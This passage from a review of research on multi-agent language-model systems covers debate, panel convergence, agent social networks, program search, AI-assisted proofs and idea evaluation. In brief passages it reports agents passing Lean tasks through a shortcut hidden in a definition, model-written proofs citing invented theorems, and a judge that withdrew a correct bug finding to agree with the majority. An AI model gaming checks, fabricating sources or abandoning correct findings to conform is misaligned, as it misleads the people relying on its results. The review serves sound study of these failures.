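In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed both the answers agents start with and how much weight agents give each other. For the starting answers, they drew ten from a model and chose five with as few duplicates as possible. This variety is useful only if it makes the right answer more likely to be among the five.

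The second change was to train agents by reinforcement learning to state their confidence from 0 to 10 and to consider others' confidence. If three wrong agents each report a confidence of 3 and two right ones each report 8, the right answer outweighs the wrong one by 16 to 9, even though fewer agents chose it. Zhu and colleagues prove that the expected belief in the right answer then rises from round to round if confident answers are more often correct.

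The table averages their results over six benchmarks, in per cent.

| Method | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 71.4 | 65.4 |
| Ordinary debate | 70.3 | 66.7 |
| Immediate vote | 74.3 | 68.5 |
| Debate from varied answers | 74.9 | 69.5 |
| Debate with stated confidence | 75.5 | 70.9 |
| Both changes | 76.0 | 70.8 |

Both changes moved debate slightly ahead of voting. The comparison gave debate an advantage, however, because choosing varied answers required ten samples, while the vote used five. The agents that stated their confidence had also received extra training. Zhu and colleagues partly control for this with agents trained only to choose the best answer, without a reward for accurate confidence. When both groups started from varied answers, the confidence reward added 2.0 points for Qwen and 0.9 for Llama. A vote weighted by the trained agents' confidence in their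 first answers would show whether any of that gain depends on debate.

Varied starting answers raised the share of questions with at least one correct first answer from 79.2% to 91.0% for Qwen, and from 74.2% to 90.3% for Llama. Final accuracy rose much less. On MMLU, the largest benchmark, Qwen went from 72.7% in ordinary debate to 74.3%, still below voting at 76.4%. Groups therefore often failed to adopt the right answer even when a member had it. The natural variety of first answers barely correlated with how much a debate helped (0.07 and 0.019).

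### Unanimous after one round

Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, measured both agreement and accuracy. Seven models from seven companies judged whether 600 short programs were correct, first without seeing each other's verdicts and then in three rounds of debate. In each round, each model saw the other six verdicts and up to 400 characters of reasoning for each. Shu determined which programs were correct by running them through a full set of tests.

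For the 291 programs with usable verdicts in every round, unanimity rose from 39.5% to 95.2% after one round and to 99.3% after three. The accuracy of the majority verdict rose from 91.8% to 92.4%, a difference of two programs. At the start, the panel was wrong about 24 programs but split on 16 of them, and a user could have noticed the disagreement. By the end, it was wrong about 22 programs and unanimous on all of them.

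Shu then repeated the first round of debate with parts of it removed. The table covers the 280 programs with usable verdicts in every version.

| What the judges saw before revising | Unanimous verdicts |
|---|---|
| First verdicts, before any revision | 43.2% |
| A request to look again, with no peer verdicts | 83.6% |
| Random verdicts with stock reasons | 78.2% |
| Real verdicts without reasons | 89.6% |
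| Real verdicts with reasons | 93.9% |

Agreement rose by 50.7 points, and 40.4 of those came from asking agents to look again, without any exchange between them. Seeing their peers' real verdicts added 6.0 points, and seeing the reasons added the other 4.3. The request to look again was worded differently from the original task, which may explain part of the 40.4-point gain. The result is still good evidence that agents can converge without persuading each other. It also departs from the model in *Debate or Vote*, where agents change their beliefs only by counting answers.

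Shu's evidence that judges follow random verdicts is weaker. When a judge changed its answer after seeing them, it moved towards the displayed majority 89.5% of the time. But each random verdict had an 82% chance of being "correct", to match the real ones. With six such verdicts, about 99% of the cases without a tie have a majority for "correct". Nearly all of these changes were therefore from "incorrect" to "correct", and judges that ignored the verdicts might have made the same changes, since most programs worked. A fairer test would use random verdicts with a majority for "incorrect" half the time.

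Some judges openly deferred to the others. One had found a real bug but withdrew the finding after seeing the others' verdicts, explaining that "the majority of reviewers correctly identified this as a correct implementation". The judges ended with a unanimous wrong verdict on seven disputed programs in the sample.

The results mostly describe easy cases. Shu dropped 277 of the 600 programs after the first debate round because at least one judge, usually the same model, gave no readable verdict. The dropped programs were about eight times as likely as the rest to have split the panel 4–3. Agreement made the same jump without that model, from 55.4% to 95.3%, but about half the programs still dropped out over the three rounds.

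Debate can remove useful disagreement. Shu ran a fifth of the tests on each program and replaced one judge's vote with the result. Before the debate, this corrected the majority verdict for two programs, both 4–3 splits. After one round of debate it corrected none, because changing one vote can't overturn a larger majority. A group with access to tests should therefore run them before its members talk.

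### An answer that nobody had at first

Neither theory explains how debate could produce an answer that no agent gave at the start. Hu and colleagues' theory requires at least one agent to start with the correct answer. In the counting model, an agent can still pick an unstated answer by chance, but debate makes this less likely. For example, if an answer has 1 of an agent's 10 units of belief and five other units are added for answers that other agents name, its share falls from 1/10 to 1/15.

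Real agents exchange reasoning as well as answers, so a group could in principle combine one agent's correct first step with another's correct second step. To see whether this happens, researchers can look at the questions that every agent got wrong at first. These made up about a fifth of the questions for Qwen in Zhu and colleagues' ordinary debates, but the overall accuracy figures don't show how many the group later solved. In Shu's data, all seven judges were wrong about eight programs before the debate. Debate corrected only two verdicts in total, so it fixed at most two of those eight. A yes-or-no verdict leaves little room for invention, so results might differ on longer problems, but researchers would still need to check that the agents wouldn't have found the answer by trying again.

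### Agreeing in words

Agents can also sound much more or less agreeable without changing their positions. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had groups of two or three models discuss 50 political and social opinion questions. Each time an agent replied, it was told to be friendly, neutral or hostile, and it reported how strongly it agreed with the argument it was answering and which answer option it now chose.

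Under friendly instructions, agents reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of replies, depending on the models and group size. Under hostile instructions, they did so in 10% to 19%. Yet 92% to 97% of agents' final choices matched their first ones. Someone who read only the conversation could think agents had changed their minds when only the prompt had changed.

This is compatible with Shu's finding that panels quickly become unanimous. Judges kept a similar share of their verdicts, 88%, in Shu's first round of debate. A single dissenter prevents a panel of seven from being unanimous, so a few changes, nearly all in the same direction, can make a divided panel unanimous. Unanimity therefore exaggerates how much individual agents change their positions. Qian's questions have no right answer, so keeping the same answer there isn't evidence of stubbornness.

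### When agreement spreads without evidence

The formula that Hu and colleagues use also shows how an echo can arise. An agent might start out thinking a claim is as likely to be true as false, then read five posts supporting it, each twice as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. If the agent treats the posts as independent, its odds rise to 32 to 1 (2⁵), and it is 97% sure. But if four of the posts just repeat the first, the evidence justifies odds of only 2 to 1, or 67%. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) gives the same explanation for debates, in which varied answers can strengthen a correct view while correlated answers can entrench a shared misconception.

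On a social network, agents also influence whose posts they see next. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, built a minimal platform where language agents could post, repost and follow one another. According to PPC Land's *Social media platform interventions fail to address core structural problems researchers find*, the platform developed echo chambers, very unequal attention and a bias towards extreme voices, and the researchers traced these to its basic structure rather than to a manipulative algorithm.

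Reposting and following can plausibly produce all three. A repost shows an author's message to new readers, some of whom follow the author and repost the next message, so a small early lead grows. If agents mostly repost what they agree with, they tend to discover and follow like-minded accounts. If strongly worded posts attract more reposts, extreme accounts gain followers faster. These effects can occur without any agent being persuaded. Some of Moltbook's communities similarly became more uniform mainly through who joined and who left.

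Larooij and Törnberg then tried six proposed remedies. The benefits were modest, and some remedies made existing problems worse. This makes sense if the problems come from a feedback loop between reposting and following, because changing what agents see leaves that loop in place.

*Simulating Social Media Using Large Language Models* compared three ways of choosing posts for agents' feeds. One showed the most liked and most commented posts from accounts an agent followed, and another drew on posts from all users. The third, a "bridging" feed, favoured posts liked by agents with opposing political views and led to more constructive and less toxic conversation across political divides. But a more civil tone doesn't show that attention became more equal or that agents learned anything from the other side. Qian's agents also became much more agreeable when told to be friendly, but almost all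 kept their original answers.

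## Is any of it useful?

Judging whether agents' output is useful requires a standard from outside their conversation, because agents can become more varied or more agreeable without producing anything useful. Researchers have used automatic scoring of solutions, expert ratings of ideas, and the performance of models trained on the agents' text.

### Searching with an automatic checker

FunSearch and its successor AlphaEvolve, both from Google DeepMind, search for solutions by keeping a population of computer programs. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025), the search starts with a few simple programs that attempt the same problem, such as packing circles into a square. The system puts some of the better programs into a language model's prompt, and the model writes altered versions. A scoring program then runs each new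 version and scores it, and the high scorers are used in later prompts. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) says that when the database of programs is full, the system ranks them by measures such as score or diversity and deletes some.

In AlphaEvolve's search mode, each program searches for a better solution instead of outputting one directly. It gets a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to improve on the best solution so far. One slow call to a language model can therefore start a fast search through millions of candidates.

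Georgiev and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known solution to most of them and improved on several. In an earlier test on 54 sizes of matrix multiplication, it matched the best known method for 38 and beat it for 14, according to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026). *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) used an open-source version to build grids of zeros and ones with many ones but no forbidden pattern.

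These useful results came from a population of programs, not of agents in conversation. Not every such search needs a population. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) reports ten new records on Packomania, a public list of the best known packings, at a cost of $28. The system made one model call per step and kept a current best candidate, with no database of competing ones.

### Proofs by groups, and proofs by one person with a model

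Proofs written as computer code in Lean can be checked more strictly, because the program accepts a proof only if every step follows. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, tested AI systems on 353 open questions from a catalogue of problems by the mathematician Paul Erdős and his collaborators. Their fullest system used ten subagents per attempt, which took partial proofs from a shared database, added their own, and could call AlphaProof, a specialised theorem prover. Lean doesn't score unfinished proofs, so a cheaper model ranked them by plausibility, clarity and novelty. The system solved nine problems at a few hundred dollars each, including two that had been open for 56 years.

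The researchers then gave the same nine problems to subagents that shared nothing, and these also solved all nine, so sharing wasn't necessary. On problems 125 and 138, the full system cost between a fifth and a half as much as the independent subagents. On the other seven, it cost roughly twice as much.

Even the savings may not all come from sharing. Adding AlphaProof without the shared database made independent subagents more efficient on problem 125. AlphaProof made little difference on problem 138, so the shared database is a likelier explanation for the savings there. The comparison also favours the full system because it covers only problems that system had already solved. Independent subagents might have solved some of the other 344.

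Much larger groups have also produced proofs. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) describe two in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*. In August 2026, an unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude worked on the Riemann hypothesis, which says that certain points of a function all lie on one line. The model generated over 600 ideas, coordinated about 60 subagents and proved that more than 66% of the points lie on that line, up from the previous record of about 42%. In September, about 10,000 OpenAI agents took 88 hours to prove that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time when a smooth outside force drives the fluid.

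Both results show that large groups of agents can produce more than noise. They don't show how much the agents gained from one another. To measure that, somebody would have to run agents that work alone on the same total number of output tokens, about 130 billion in OpenAI's case.

The November 2026 proof of the full Riemann hypothesis is credited to Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, rather than to a population of agents (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

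### What a checker misses

A checker can accept a valid proof of a statement that differs from the intended one. Tsoukalas and colleagues' system first proved a version of problem 125 that used a different notion of density from the one Erdős probably intended. The researchers corrected the statement, and the system solved it again. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite another group of agents that passed 34 of 71 Lean tasks through a shortcut hidden in a definition.

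A correct answer may also be already known. One screening of 700 Erdős problems produced 212 candidate solutions. Of the 200 that graders assessed, 63 were correct and 13 were meaningful, but most of those 13 were rediscoveries. People also remain heavily involved in this work. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) counted entries in a public register of AI activity on Erdős problems, with data up to June 2026. It found fewer entries for AI working alone than for human–AI collaboration, for literature search, or for translating known results into formal code.

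The failed proofs show why a checker is useful. Tsoukalas and colleagues found that many of the highest-ranked ones left the whole difficulty in a single unproved step that restated the problem. Others relied on theorems that the model had invented and attributed to the literature. Lean rejected them all, but Moltbook has no such check, so a proof like these could have collected upvotes there.

### Does the checker do all the work?

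These successes may come from selection alone. If a model produces enough attempts and a reliable program picks the best, the agents don't need to exchange anything. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) tests a related claim by comparing elaborate evolutionary systems with two much simpler methods.

In the first method, independent sampling, a model writes many programs separately and the best is kept. In the second, sequential sampling, the model writes a batch, is given a random selection of the programs that ran, regardless of their scores, and writes another batch. The table shows how often each method did at least as well as the elaborate system, which was ShinkaEvolve for the first two kinds of task and AIDE for the third.

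| Tasks | Limit per task | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical bounds | $20 | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Optimisation heuristics | 50 programs | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Machine-learning competitions | 24 hours | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

These results are evidence against using elaborate rules to manage a population. The evidence for each mathematical problem is limited, though, because the researchers could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem.

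A model seems to gain a modest advantage from reading earlier programs, even when nobody selects the best ones for it. Sequential sampling, which lets the model read them, beat independent sampling on four of the nine mathematical problems, lost on two and tied on three. In the competitions, it won seven of ten.

The way people set up the problem mattered more than the search method. On one problem, all three methods lowered the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. The researchers then reformulated the problem to cover a wider class of functions, and all three methods reached 0.3482, a further drop about 20 times as large as the first. Expert hints in the prompt also helped ShinkaEvolve, which matched its published circle-packing result in all three runs with hints but in only one of three without them. Both findings support the view that people supply much of the novelty, at least by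 deciding where to search.

The best reply to the sceptic is that agents can pass on partial results. *Agentic Discovery of Exchange-Correlation Density Functionals* (2026) argues that isolated agents each rediscover the same dead ends, whereas an agent that reads about a failed approach can skip it. In *CORAL*, Qu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built a system around this idea. Several agents work on the same problem in separate folders and share a library of scored attempts, notes and reusable tools, but rarely talk directly. In one packing task, the library included a folder on approaches that "NEVER worked".

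In the hardest test, agents had to make a program run in fewer processor cycles. The previous best known result was 1,363 cycles. A single agent reached 1,350 after 56 evaluations, and four agents with a shared library reached 1,103 after 596. The group ran over ten times as many evaluations, so it would probably have beaten the single agent even without sharing.

Qu and colleagues therefore compared the group with the best of four independent runs, and the group did better on all three tasks they tried. This is the most direct evidence that exchange helps, but the budgets may again have been unequal. Four runs as long as the reported single-agent run would total about 224 evaluations, well short of the group's 596.

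The group's history also suggests that agents benefited from each other's work. In the cycle-reduction task, 36% of attempts started from another agent's code, and 17% of these set a new record. The rate for all attempts was 9%, which implies about 5% for the rest. But agents probably used each other's code mostly when it was the best available, and an attempt that starts near the record is more likely to break it. Comparing attempts that started from equally good code would be fairer.

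Notes also helped an agent working alone. Without them, its result worsened from 1,350 to 1,601 cycles. Some of the benefit of a shared library may therefore come from keeping written records, whoever wrote them.

### When experts are the judges

Most ideas can't be checked automatically, so researchers ask people to rate them. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), a survey, reports that AI research proposals got higher novelty ratings than human ones, with no significant difference in feasibility. But the AI systems produced many ideas and submitted a selection, while each person contributed one. Selection alone could produce a large gap. If ratings of human and AI ideas followed the same bell curve, the best of 100 AI ideas would on average be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. The survey recommends that researchers report how many ideas each side generated and how they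 chose among them.

An idea rated as highly novel isn't necessarily useful, and may be unusual because it wouldn't work. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) plotted expert ratings from an earlier study and found that proposals rated as more novel tended to be rated as less feasible.

Evidence that groups of agents have better ideas than single agents comes mainly from ratings by other models. *Beyond Brainstorming* (2025) compared groups with a single agent that revised its own proposal. The groups scored higher on strategic vision, integration of ideas and rigour. Two language models judged the proposals, and the researchers checked their scores against human ratings. A group also writes more text than a single agent, which could explain part of its lead.

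In Chen and colleagues' experiments, DeepSeek-V3 rated the quality of the proposals and had also written most of them. That is a weak test, since models tend to rate their own output more highly. A panel of models may not help much, because models make similar mistakes. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a panel of nine model judges whose errors overlapped so much that it was equivalent to about two independent votes.

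*Evaluating Novelty in AI-Generated Research Plans Using Multi-Workflow LLM Pipelines* (2026) uses a better procedure. Six experts each rated five proposals in their own field for novelty, feasibility and impact, without knowing which system had written them. The resulting 30 sets of ratings are too few to detect a small difference between systems.

Chen and colleagues argue that the higher quality of the expert-role groups' proposals doesn't make up for their lack of variety. Whether that is right depends on how many proposals can be tested. A laboratory that can test only one would prefer the expert-role groups' proposals, which are better on average. But if it can easily test all fifty, can tell which ones work, and needs only one success, fifty different ideas would be more likely to include one than fifty versions of a good idea.

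### When the ideas are carried out

Carrying out an idea is a harder test than rating it. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe two such tests with very different outcomes. Google's ScientistTwo, an automated research pipeline, tried to improve on the published methods for 107 problems from machine-learning papers and reportedly succeeded on 86. Nine human reviewers rated 33 of its papers about as highly as accepted papers written by humans. Across 33 of the problems, the average cost was around $3,800 each.

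In the other test, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 got the same starting points as two human teams preparing conference papers. After six days it had done substantial engineering, but experts rejected both of its papers. ScientistTwo used the same model for its coding and experiments, so the model alone doesn't explain the difference. ScientistTwo's tasks came with datasets and programs that scored each attempt, which probably helped. Neither test compared a group with a single agent.

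Gusev and Bernal Neira also gave groups of agents a research field and told them to make progress. Within weeks the agents had written more notes, drafts and proofs than the two researchers could assess. The researchers found no major scientific error in the part they checked, and estimate that a full review would take months. Until someone does that review, nobody can say how much of the output is new or useful. More output may add little that people can use unless it is also easier to check.

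### Agent posts as training data

Text that nobody wants to read could still help or harm a model trained on it. In *The Moltbook Files*, Brach and colleagues retrained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model, on about 232,000 Moltbook posts, using three settings that each changed the model more than the last. They then tested the model on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The score they emphasise is the share of questions for which the model assigns the highest probability to the one true answer among those offered.

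At the strongest setting, the score fell from 0.366 to 0.187. The researchers also trained the model on the same number of Reddit posts. Without that comparison, the drop would suggest that agents' posts are unusually bad for a model's truthfulness.

| Setting | After Moltbook posts | After Reddit posts |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0.366 | 0.366 |
| Low | 0.231 | 0.209 |
| Medium | 0.212 | 0.213 |
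| High | 0.187 | 0.214 |

Training on Reddit posts lowered the score to 0.214 at the strongest setting, a drop 85% as large as the one Moltbook posts caused. At the low setting, Reddit posts lowered the score more than Moltbook posts did. Averaged over the three settings, the scores are almost identical, at 0.210 for Moltbook and 0.212 for Reddit. The drop is therefore probably caused by something both kinds of training have in common rather than by agents.

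Moltbook may still be slightly worse than Reddit under heavy training, since its scores kept falling while Reddit's did not. But TruthfulQA has only 817 questions, so the gap of 0.027 at the high setting is about 22 questions and could easily be due to chance.

Brach and colleagues suggest that the common cause is training on social media. Another possibility is that training an assistant on almost any large collection of raw text weakens habits it learned earlier. Training it on a similar amount of encyclopedia text would help distinguish between the two explanations.

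The experiment tested for harm, so it can't show whether the posts are useful. It also measured truthfulness rather than variety, so it doesn't test Kong and colleagues' suggestion that conversations between agents could contribute to model collapse. To measure usefulness, researchers could test whether training on Moltbook posts teaches skills such as controlling a phone or repairing an agent's memory files, and compare the results with training on Reddit posts about the same subjects.

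### A fair test of a group

A fair test of whether a group adds value could compare one agent, isolated agents and connected agents on equal budgets, like the experiment proposed for finding the cause of narrowing. Here, a checker would score each arrangement on its best result instead of its variety. Comparing the isolated agents with the single agent would show the value of several separate starts.

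The budget should include the cost of ranking and checking, and of attempting problems that remain unsolved. Tsoukalas and colleagues point out that their figure of a few hundred dollars per solution excludes the cost of searching all 353 problems for the ones their system could solve. All the arrangements should also use the same model, prompts, tools and formulation of the problem.

The judge should not be a member of the group. If no program can check the results, experts should rate them without knowing which arrangement produced them, and try out the best ones where possible.

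Someone also has to compare the results with earlier human work before calling them new. Software can help with the search, but Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a tool that found nothing when the earlier source was missing from its collections. They also describe a system that drew about 6,500 candidate problems from published papers and selected 77 results by automated grading. Experts reviewed only fifteen, and one result later turned out to be already known.
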